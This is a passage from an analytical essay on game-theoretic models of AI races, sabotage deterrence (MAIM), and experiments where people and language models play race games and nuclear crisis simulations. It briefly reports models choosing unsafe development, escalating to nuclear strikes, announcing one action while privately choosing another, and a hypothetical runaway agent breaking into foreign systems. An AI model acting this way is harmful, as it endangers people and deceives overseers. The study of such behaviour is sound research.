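If the rival races: C ≥ s × W × L × (exp(B) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

When C is between 1.59 and 8.86, two evenly matched states can either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. Roussel and colleagues call this range the world of Trust. Both states race when C is below the range and pause when it is above. If one state has a large lead of 0.2 and C is 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, while the rival races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

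The conditions depend on W and C only through the ratio W/(1 + C). This ratio is the highest risk of catastrophe that a state would accept to win instead of its rival, which is the same quantity as enmity in the 2013 model. The threshold of 1.59 corresponds to an enmity of 0.39, and 8.86 to about 0.10. So an evenly matched state pauses alone only if it would accept at most a 10% risk of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into victory. If W is 1, a cost of 9 is an enmity of 0.1, so the 2013 model does cover costs above 1, although Roussel and colleagues present them as something that Armstrong and colleagues did not allow. The apparent difference comes from where each model sets zero utility.

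The 15% is a borrowed number. Roussel and colleagues cite the survey behind Aarne and Petrie's 10%, noting that between 38% and 51% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters of this magnitude. They also cite an older survey with a combined 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes. Both surveys asked about AI development in general, whereas the model needs the risk if the winner raced, and assumes that the risk after a pause is zero. Roussel and colleagues varied W and σ in their charts but kept s at 0.85. For evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, changing s gives these thresholds for C:

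| Risk of catastrophe if the winner raced | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.76 | 4.21 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 21.27 |

A more dangerous race makes it easier for states to agree on a mutual pause but harder for one to pause alone. If C is 7, states that put the risk at 5% pause whatever the other does, while states that put it at 15% pause only if they trust each other. This seems backward, but it happens because s determines both the risk of racing and the speed a state gains from it, so cutting corners gains less when the race is safer. If we lower the risk to 5% but keep the old speed advantage, both thresholds rise, to 6.77 and 32.1. To use the model, we would have to know how much speed a state gains by taking a given risk, and no survey measured this.

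Roussel and colleagues did not estimate C either. They argued that governments and the public increasingly see a loss of control as costly, citing an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, new AI safety institutes, and a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. They concluded that a moratorium might be closer to states' self-interest than people commonly assume, though competition still dominates. The evidence shows growing concern, but people may be more worried because they think catastrophe is more likely, not because they think it would be more costly. In this model, a higher probability and a higher cost can have opposite effects on a state that faces a racing rival. With all other inputs fixed, a higher C or a smaller winner's advantage can only favor pausing.

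### When the size of the disaster drops out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a much gloomier result, that the size of a possible catastrophe has no effect on when a state deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first state to deploy pays an investment cost I. The system has an economic value V and is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a loss of D. The state that comes second gets a share S of the value. The two payoffs are

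Deploy first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Come second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term with D is the same in both lines, so D doesn't affect the comparison. Deploying first is better if V is above I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, the second state gets nothing, and D is 100. The threshold for deployment is then 12.5. If V is 20, deploying first is worth 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and coming second is worth −20. A state therefore deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built the system. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the suicide region. Here it runs from 12.5 to 37.5, above which deploying first has a positive expected value. Raising D to 1,000 makes the catastrophe worse but doesn't deter deployment, because the threshold stays at 12.5 while the top of the region rises to 262.5.

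This result depends on what happens if a state waits. In both of Tan's lines, someone deploys the system at the same moment and with the same safety, and the only question is who. Neither line represents a world in which both states hold back. For a nuclear standoff, Tan instead gives waiting a payoff of 0, on the grounds that a credible threat of retaliation preserves the peace. With π as the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, the threshold for attacking is

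(I + (1 − π)D) / π

which does rise with D. It is also exactly the formula for the upper end of the suicide region when S is 0. The AI race and the nuclear standoff therefore differ only in the payoff for waiting.

Ellsberg's q connects the two cases. Suppose that if a state waits, its rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nothing happens. If S is 0, the threshold for deployment becomes

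(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

With I at 10 and π at 0.8, this gives:

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | D = 100 | D = 1,000 | D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 | 1,262.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 | 2,512.5 |

The top row is Tan's AI race and the bottom row is his nuclear standoff. The disaster has no effect on a state's choice only if the state is certain that its rival will go ahead. If there is even a 10% chance that the rival holds back, a large enough D deters deployment at any given V. The bottom row is just as extreme, because Ellsberg built his model around the danger that an enemy strikes while a state waits.

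Tan defends the assumption that the rival will accelerate by distinguishing his model from the one by Abraham and colleagues, which describes states deciding whether to start a race. In his model, the race is already under way and the rival accelerates by default. That may be right for some moments near the end of a race. But it sets a leader's belief that the rival will accelerate to 100%, and Tan offers no measurement of that belief.

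The cancellation also requires both systems to be equally safe. Tan relaxes this assumption for a state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If the state gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's 75%, and D is 100, its threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25, because deploying first now seems to protect the world. Under the same formula, a state that gives its own system 75% and the rival's 80% has a threshold of 20, and a worse catastrophe gives it a reason to hold back.

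Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, would not slow the race by itself, because states would only revise D upward. This follows if nothing else changes, but a disaster that frightened both governments could also make each less sure that the other would go ahead. The table shows how much a small change in that belief can matter.

Tan did not calibrate any of these inputs. He drew the current US-China race as a point inside the suicide region without estimating V, π or D. His most robust finding is that giving the second state a larger share of the value raises the threshold for every value of q. In the example, a 40% share raises it from 12.5 to 62.5. The finding does not depend on knowing how bad a catastrophe would be.

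### Firms that stand to lose their profits

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI so safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether two firms that care only about profit could slow down without a government. They found that a higher risk of disaster favors restraint.

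Each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above this threshold. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

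In the simplest version, the hazard λ, which is the rate at which disaster strikes, is constant above the threshold. If both firms race forever, their profits grow at the rate α − β and they face the hazard throughout. If both keep pace with the safety threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but the firms run no risk. With a discount rate r, which measures how much less future profits count, the values of the two paths relative to current profit are

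Race: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Keep pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Keeping pace is worth more than racing if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. Below this cutoff, lasting restraint can't be an equilibrium, because racing is worth more and a firm can guarantee itself at least that value by racing. Above a second cutoff, (1 − g)α, or 1 in this example, permanent racing by both firms can't be an equilibrium, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, either lasting restraint or permanent racing can be an equilibrium. The result ruling out permanent racing, like most of the paper, concerns strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the state of safety research.

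In this model, a leading firm can reduce the risk of disaster by slowing down, because its rival is behind and creates no danger until it passes the safety threshold. In Tan's model, a state that waits faces the same risk from a rival. Fudenberg and Koh raise the probability of a disaster, while Tan raises its severity. Tan's threshold also depends on probability, and doubles from 12.5 to 25 if the chance of a safe system falls from 80% to 40%, because the prize is then less likely.

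Fudenberg and Koh chose their numerical values for illustration, but they proved their main results for all values within the model, including the result that faster safety progress and more patient firms favor restraint. Using profits as payoffs makes part of the measurement problem easier, because researchers could try to estimate α and β from company accounts and don't have to assign a utility to extinction. However, the hazard remains unmeasured, and profits don't capture a chief executive's own desire to stay alive. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted the wider losses to society.

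### Payoffs that govern imitation

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy's payoff determines how likely others are to copy it rather than representing a player's preferences. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), which Han co-wrote, simulates populations of developers who either always follow safety precautions or always ignore them. Ignoring them makes development s times as fast but carries a probability p that the developer loses everything.

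If the race is short and the final prize B is much larger than any earlier income, two careful developers get B/2 each over the race. Two reckless ones finish s times sooner but run a risk p of losing the prize, so each gets (1 − p)s times as much per unit of time on average. The group therefore does better with careful development if p is above 1 − 1/s. But a reckless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so reckless behavior spreads through a population in which everyone interacts with everyone as long as p is below 1 − 1/(3s). If recklessness doubles the speed, it spreads at risks between 50% and 83% even though all developers would be better off if they were all careful.

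The size of the prize cancels out of both limits, so we don't need to know it as long as it is large. Cimpeanu and colleagues varied p from 0 to 1 and s from 1 to 5, and kept the prize at 10,000, the income from each round at 4 and the cost of precautions at 1. Unsafe behavior became less common over almost all of this range when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. A regular grid, in which every developer has the same number of neighbors, made almost no difference.

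These payoffs raise a different question of measurement. To check the model, we would not ask developers what they want but observe whether they copy successful rivals, and how strongly. Cimpeanu and colleagues set the strength of this tendency to a single value. (Experimenters can avoid the problem by paying players themselves, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where two careful players earn 59 points each.)

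### Looking for mechanisms

Cimpeanu and colleagues give the lack of data as a reason to build models, since a model can show what might happen and how a policy might change it. Armstrong and colleagues list several ways to make their model more realistic, but write that "the simple model is enough to gain useful insights". Aarne and Petrie likewise say that their model helps identify the key factors. On this defense, the numbers are placeholders. The modeller is looking for a mechanism, such as a team's temptation to cut safety when a rival makes progress, and that mechanism can be real even if every number is wrong.

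The defense works for conclusions that stay the same over the whole plausible range of inputs, such as the benefits of lower enmity, faster detection and shared gains. It doesn't work for a claim that a particular treaty would hold, because that depends on whether victory is worth 1.5 or 3. The defense is also weaker for Tan's cancellation than it first appears. Nobody has a reason to wait if a catastrophe will happen anyway, but this effect reaches full strength only when one belief equals exactly 100%, so choosing not to measure that belief affects the result.

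Some mechanisms also have opposite effects in games with different structures, which varying the numbers within one model would not reveal. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities. Teams in their model choose a safety level once, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take to win. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their latest systems. Firms in their model keep watching each other and can punish a rival that speeds up by speeding up themselves. Whether AI companies should disclose their progress therefore depends partly on whether their rivals could still respond in time. Evidence about development schedules would help answer that more than a better estimate of anyone's utilities.

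## Deterring a rival's AI project by threat of sabotage

A government that fears losing an AI race can attack its rival's project instead of speeding up its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of such attacks could deter states from seeking dominance through AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being struck first.

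Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the reasoning again while answering critics. It has four steps:

1. A state that alone has superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could invent weapons that let it dominate every rival. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger.
2. Other states could not trust a promise to use the AI peacefully, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
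3. They would be able to disrupt it, because advanced AI depends on huge data centers, fragile chip supply chains and companies with lax security. They could begin with covert sabotage and go on to open cyberattacks and missile strikes.
4. A state that expects this response will not make the attempt.

The main trigger they have in mind is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney points out that the proposal both predicts that states will threaten sabotage anyway and recommends making these threats more stable, for instance through inspections and a clear order of escalation.

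### When the threat works

The two conditions below are a reconstruction of this argument. Call the state that seeks dominance the developer and the state that threatens it the rival, and give the present balance of power a utility of 0 for each. If the rival attacks whenever it detects an attempt, the developer prefers to hold back when

(1 − d × k) × V − d × L < 0

V is the developer's utility for an uninterrupted attempt, allowing for the chance of losing control of the AI. The rival detects the attempt with probability d, and its sabotage then stops the project with probability k. L is the harm an attack does to the developer apart from the lost prize, such as ruined data centers or a wider war.

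The rival prefers to carry out its threat when

c × k × D > R

Here c measures how close the rival thinks the project is, as the probability that it will give the developer dominance unless somebody stops it. D is the utility the rival loses if the developer gains dominance, and R is the utility it loses by attacking, mainly from the risk of retaliation. V and L are the developer's utilities. The developer has to guess c, D and R to judge whether the threat is real.

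Suppose the rival assigns −100 to being dominated, so D is 100. If R is 20, the rival is indifferent between the consequences of attacking and a 20% chance of domination. One could learn this only from a standard gamble. If k is 0.5, the rival attacks when c is above 20/(0.5 × 100), or 40%. Like Ellsberg's critical risk, this 40% is a threshold for striking first, but it concerns what the other side is about to build.

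Suppose that V = 50, d = 0.8 and L = 60 for the developer. An attempt is then worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.8 × 60 = −18 to the developer if the rival would attack, and 50 if it would not.

If the rival puts c at 35%, attacking would prevent an expected loss of 17.5 but cause a loss of 20. The rival therefore does not attack, and a developer who knows this goes ahead. If an intelligence report raises the rival's estimate of c to 45%, attacking would prevent an expected loss of 22.5, so the rival would attack, and a developer who knows this holds back. A change of ten percentage points in the rival's belief about the developer's laboratories reverses both decisions, although neither government's preferences nor the project has changed.

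A developer who thinks c is 35% when it is really 45% goes ahead and gets attacked. A developer who is unsure holds back only if it is at least 74% confident that the rival would attack. An outside analyst knows even less. If we know R and k only to within a factor of two in either direction, the rival's threshold could be as low as 10/(1 × 100) = 10% or as high as 40/(0.25 × 100) = 160%. At 160%, the rival would never attack.

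### Whether sabotage would cost enough

Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state that gives up its AI program to avoid an attack loses about as much as it would in a successful attack. In the developer's condition, this means L is 0. The left side then can't fall below 0 as long as V is positive, however good the rival is at sabotage, because the developer loses nothing by trying.

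Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM would be useful even against a state that continued its project despite the threat. Sabotage would slow the project, make the developer spend money on protection, and push it toward less dangerous methods. They also doubted that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it faced such a response. The reply is reasonable, but slowing a project achieves less than deterring it.

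The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, published a longer single-author critique, *Refining MAIM* (2025), which lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and argues that the proposal fails several of them. Developers watch their models closely during training, so they could notice interference and restore a saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about AI races, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress, though more slowly.

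If sabotage can only delay a project, MIRI argued, states would have to threaten wider punishment, which brings a greater risk of war. The two conditions show why this is awkward. Suppose the rival can choose between a covert cyberattack and missile strikes on data centers, with these invented values:

| | Covert cyberattack | Missile strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping the project (k) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
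| Cost to the rival (R) | 4 | 60 |
| Extra loss to the developer (L) | 5 | 100 |
| Rival prefers this to doing nothing if c is above | 20% | 75% |
| Value of the attempt to a developer who expects this | 38 | −62 |

The rival would launch the cyberattack on slight suspicion, but the developer would go ahead anyway. The developer would be deterred if it expected missile strikes, but the rival would prefer them to the cyberattack only if it were more than 93% sure the project was about to succeed. With other numbers, as in the earlier example, one kind of attack may be both credible and damaging enough to deter the developer. MIRI's objection therefore depends on how well sabotage works, and there is no public record of an attack on a leading AI project that could settle this.

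Protecting data centers changes both decisions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advise against protections that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. By contrast, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller of RAND propose deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

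If resilience cuts k from 0.5 to 0.25 in the original example, the rival's threshold rises from 40% to 80%, so the rival is less likely to attack. But the developer then holds back only if it is at least 86% sure of an attack, up from 74%. Whether resilience is an improvement depends on whether one fears an attack more than an unchecked project.

### Judging how close a rival is

MIRI considered the lack of clear, observable limits the main flaw in the proposal. Fully automated AI research is a very late point to intervene. AI systems also take over research gradually, so a developer could advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggested that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI called this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

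AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that even chips and data centers, the most obvious signs of a rival's AI progress, may mislead spies. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much of its performance to better algorithms. A government might also see a rival stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that the rival was racing ahead.

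Suppose the rival starts with a 20% probability that a project is close and then finds such a stockpile. It thinks that 80% of projects near success would have one. If it thinks 25% of other projects would too, its probability rises to 44%, and in the original example it attacks. If that second figure is 35%, its probability rises only to 36%, and it waits. No government has a record of past superintelligence projects that it could use to tell whether the figure is 25% or 35%. Even if 25% is right, more than half of the attacks based on this evidence would hit projects that were not close.

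Arnold also described a spiral in which each state expects the other to attack if it seems close to succeeding, and so considers attacking first. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, applied to AI laboratories instead of bombers. A similar fear can make a developer start racing. The condition for holding back gives restraint a utility of 0, which assumes that the rival has no secret project. If the developer also assigns a utility of −100 to being dominated, and thinks its own attempt would prevent this, it goes ahead once it believes the rival would otherwise have more than an 18% chance of winning.

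Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a threat can deter without a precise limit. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also cited projections that a recursion would need months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

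The power grid is weak evidence, because we can't tell whether the threat deterred an attack or nobody wanted to attack. It is also an easier case, since a government knows when its power has gone out and only has to decide whether the damage justifies retaliation. A government facing a secret AI project first has to work out what is happening.

### How the inputs compare with nuclear deterrence

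| Input | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Event that triggers the response | A nuclear attack | Progress toward a capability threshold that nobody can yet specify |
| Effect of the response | Calculable from the number, yield and accuracy of surviving warheads | Uncertain, and possibly only a delay |
| What the deterred state could gain | The defeat of a rival, with damage that analysts can estimate | Anything from a short lead to lasting dominance |
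| Belief that prompts the response | That an attack is under way or has happened | That a project is close to success |
| Utilities of the outcomes | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

Nuclear strategists never measured utilities either, and Ellsberg made up the utility of −70 that he used. But they could calculate what a warhead would do to a city. If enough of the defender's warheads would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker's country, attacking is a bad choice under almost any plausible set of utilities, unless the attacker expects to be struck anyway. With sabotage, the physical effects are also uncertain, so whether the threat deters a rival depends more on the exact utilities and beliefs.

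Hendrycks and Khoja objected to judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. MAIM is a form of preemption, which they compared to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, so it doesn't need forces that can retaliate after a first strike. The developer can also fear an attack without knowing who would carry it out. They are right about this, and untraceable sabotage would even lower R. But preemption requires better intelligence than retaliation, because a government has to act on its estimate of c instead of waiting until an attack has happened.

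The debate over MAIM has mostly not used formal models. The closest formal model is Tan's, in which two states decide when to deploy AGI. Tan argues that an AI race has no equivalent of a second strike, because a state that built AGI and kept control of it would dominate its rival in every field. Sabotage is meant to avoid this problem by taking place before the AGI exists. In Tan's terms, it would lower the chance that the rival deploys while a state waits, so the size of a possible catastrophe would again give that state a reason to wait.

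The largest unknown is what dominance would be worth. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether a nuclear attacker would still expect its victim to destroy it in return once AGI exists. According to an interview on AI and nuclear deterrence by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, even a state with far better AI could impose little on a nuclear-armed adversary if nuclear deterrence survives, but could coerce everyone if it doesn't. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence might struggle to disable a whole arsenal, partly because governments can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks.

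Suppose the rival's loss D is 100 if superintelligence defeats its nuclear forces and 30 if it does not. With R at 20 and k at 0.5, a rival certain that its forces will be defeated attacks when c is above 40%. A rival that thinks defeat is 50% likely has a D of 65 and attacks when c is above 62%. A rival certain that its forces will survive never attacks. More submarines for the rival might therefore do as much to prevent an attack on a data center as better information about what is inside it. A smaller D raises the threshold whatever R and k are, but it rules out an attack only if R is large enough. With R at 2, even a rival certain that its forces will survive attacks when c is above about 13%.

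### Delaney's estimate

Delaney assigned probabilities to the steps of the argument for a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Given that, he gave a 60% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. Given both, he gave a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The probability that all three hold is therefore about 25%. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%.

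All three numbers are Delaney's own beliefs. His 70% is the probability that Chinese leaders will hold a certain expectation, but the rival's condition depends on the expectation itself. The claims also affect one another. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so his 60% for Chinese attacks depends on his guess about China's belief about American resolve.

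### What states could learn about each other by late 2026

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes these commitments from both governments' statements. The quoted commitments do not include inspections or disclosure of how advanced each side's projects are.

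The channel also lacked some basic procedures. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought one likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

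If a runaway American AI agent damaged a Chinese data center, Beijing might mistake the damage for deliberate sabotage, and a prompt warning through such a channel could correct that. Beijing would learn much less from the warning about whether an American project was close to superintelligence. The warning could even make Beijing think the project was closer, since an agent able to break into foreign systems is evidence of what its developer can build. A government that thinks its rival is near the threshold for attacking therefore has a reason not to report such an incident.

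Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expects the United States and China to take a further step by exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could give each side a better idea of what the other regards as dangerous. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

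Each government still had to rely largely on espionage and on what companies made public to judge how close the other side was. Arnold thought China had the easier task because American laboratories had poor security, although leading Chinese companies were releasing more of their models openly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. On Delaney's account, that belief makes Chinese sabotage less likely. Espionage can also change whether a government believes it can catch up, because access to a rival's work may let it copy that work as well as measure the rival's progress.

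## Race games and nuclear crises played by people and language models

Governments don't disclose their utilities and beliefs, so researchers have to estimate how much a government values dominating its rivals. In a race game, the experimenter sets the value of winning by paying for it, for example £2 for first place. This kind of reward is an assigned payoff. If players care only about their own money, the only unknowns are what they expect of each other and how willing they are to take risks.

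An experimenter can also remove the second unknown by paying players in lottery tickets. Suppose each unit a player earns adds half a percentage point to the chance of winning a single £50 prize. On a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, the utility of a gamble between two outcomes rises linearly with the probability of the better one. Each unit therefore adds the same amount of utility, whatever the player's attitude to risk.

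The assumption that players care only about money is harder to guarantee. A player who hates losing, or who wants to get back at a reckless rival, has payoffs that the experimenter did not assign.

### A race for a £2 prize

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had earlier modelled AI races as evolutionary games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they had people play an AI race game. Two players act as rival companies and choose safe or unsafe development in each round. A safe move advances a player 1 step, and an unsafe move 1.5. If the rival plays safe, a safe move earns 1 unit and an unsafe move earns 2.4. If the rival plays unsafe, a safe move earns 0.6 and an unsafe move earns 2.

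The race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so the average length is nine rounds. The player who is ahead at the end gets a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie share it. But a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the fraction of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum. This maximum is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If it is 60%, a winner who made three unsafe moves in nine rounds has a 20% chance of a setback.

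Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Before collecting data, they had registered two predictions, that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk would predict their unsafe moves. They measured these attitudes by asking each player to choose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

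The 10% group played unsafe somewhat more often, 64% of the time. This difference is weaker evidence about risk because the group was added later and 69% of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

A single unsafe move also carries little risk, even when the maximum chance of a setback is 90%. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. The chance of a setback is one ninth of 90%, or 10%, so the player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout. With a maximum of 60%, the same move has an expected payoff of 103. A real rival might retaliate, but the higher maximum hardly reduces the incentive to be the first to play unsafe, which may be why the two groups behaved alike.

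The finding in the paper's title comes from exploring the data after the registered predictions failed. When both players had just played safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe. This result is borderline, since it is statistically significant only if the analysis accounts for each player's first move (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 otherwise). When a player's own last move was unsafe, the estimated relation reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to play unsafe again.

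Unsafe moves put people ahead, so the leaders include many players who like taking risks. This could hide a fear of falling behind. An experimenter could separate that fear from a taste for risk by starting some randomly chosen players one step back.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In the researchers' main regressions, a player with an even chance of playing unsafe after a safe move by the rival has about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. (In the analysis they had registered in advance, this effect falls just short of significance, at p = 0.057.)

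The assigned payoffs do not explain why people answered unsafe moves with unsafe moves. A player might expect the rival to keep playing unsafe, or might resent being overtaken. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know what the player expected the rival to do next, but Fernández Domingos and Han asked about expectations only in an open question after the race. They could have paid players for accurate forecasts in every round, keeping the payments too small to change the game the way Aumann and Drèze's side bets do.

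### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game, each against a copy of itself, and compared them with Fernández Domingos and Han's human players. The second column of figures below comes from sorting the human players into four groups by their pattern of play and matching each model to the group its play most resembled. One group started cautiously.

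| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Play closest to the cautious group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% |
| People | 56% | 39% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, had a rate of unsafe moves between those of the other two Gemini models. So most of the models were more extreme than the average person, in one direction or the other, and their play varied less. Pham and colleagues found 11 recurring patterns of moves across all the recorded races. People produced all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two.

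GPT-5.4-nano's average in two-player races is nearly the same as people's, but about half of its races matched none of the 11 patterns. With three to five players, its rate of unsafe moves was 84% to 87%, though the payoffs and prompts also changed with the number of players. Someone who looked only at the two-player average might mistake the model for a good stand-in for a human player.

Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people reacted far less to the stated risk. Claude's strategy is good play for two identical players. If both always play unsafe for nine rounds, each can expect 61 units at the 10% maximum and 7 at the 90% maximum, compared with 59 if both always play safe.

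Opus 5's unsafe moves tend to follow its opponent's, but this doesn't establish that it also reciprocates. Both copies follow the stated risk, so each copy's last move shows only which risk level they were playing at. Pham and colleagues point out that these data can't separate the influence of the opponent's moves from that of the stated risk. Separating them would require making the opponent play unsafe when the risk is high.

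A person who wins 100 units receives £2, but a language model receives nothing. Its prompt only describes the units, and how strongly it acts on the description depends on its training and the rest of the prompt. The experimenter therefore does not know the model's utilities even after assigning the payoffs. Pham and colleagues showed the prompt's effect by adding a sentence about the company executive's appetite for risk, in six versions based on the six coin-flip gambles. Going from the most cautious version to the boldest raised a model's rate of unsafe moves by between 50 and 98 percentage points, although every payoff stayed the same.

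A model may also fail to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not among the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly and looked up the payoff for a single round without error. But it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time, and it answered only 17% of questions about expected payoffs correctly. If a player can't work out what a move is worth, its choices are weak evidence of its preferences. The seven models may understand the game better, but this test did not cover them.

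### A nuclear crisis without assigned payoffs

In a crisis simulation, players read a description of a confrontation and decide what to do, without being assigned payoffs. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts of this kind. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports longer games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

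In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a value, from −95 for complete surrender through 0 for a return to the starting positions to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A tactical nuclear strike on a military target had a value of 450. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, not their values.

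| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Average error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average of action minus forecast | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Games in which the model reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |

GPT-5.2 thus expected too little aggression on average and Gemini too much. The size of these errors is less informative than it seems, because the ladder only ranks actions by severity and Payne chose the gaps between its rungs. A player who forecasts a formal protest (3) and sees border incursions (50) is counted as correct, while one who forecasts a tactical strike (450) and sees a strike on a base in the homeland (575) is off by 125 points. Doubling the gaps between the nuclear rungs would have changed the average errors without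 any change in the forecasts.

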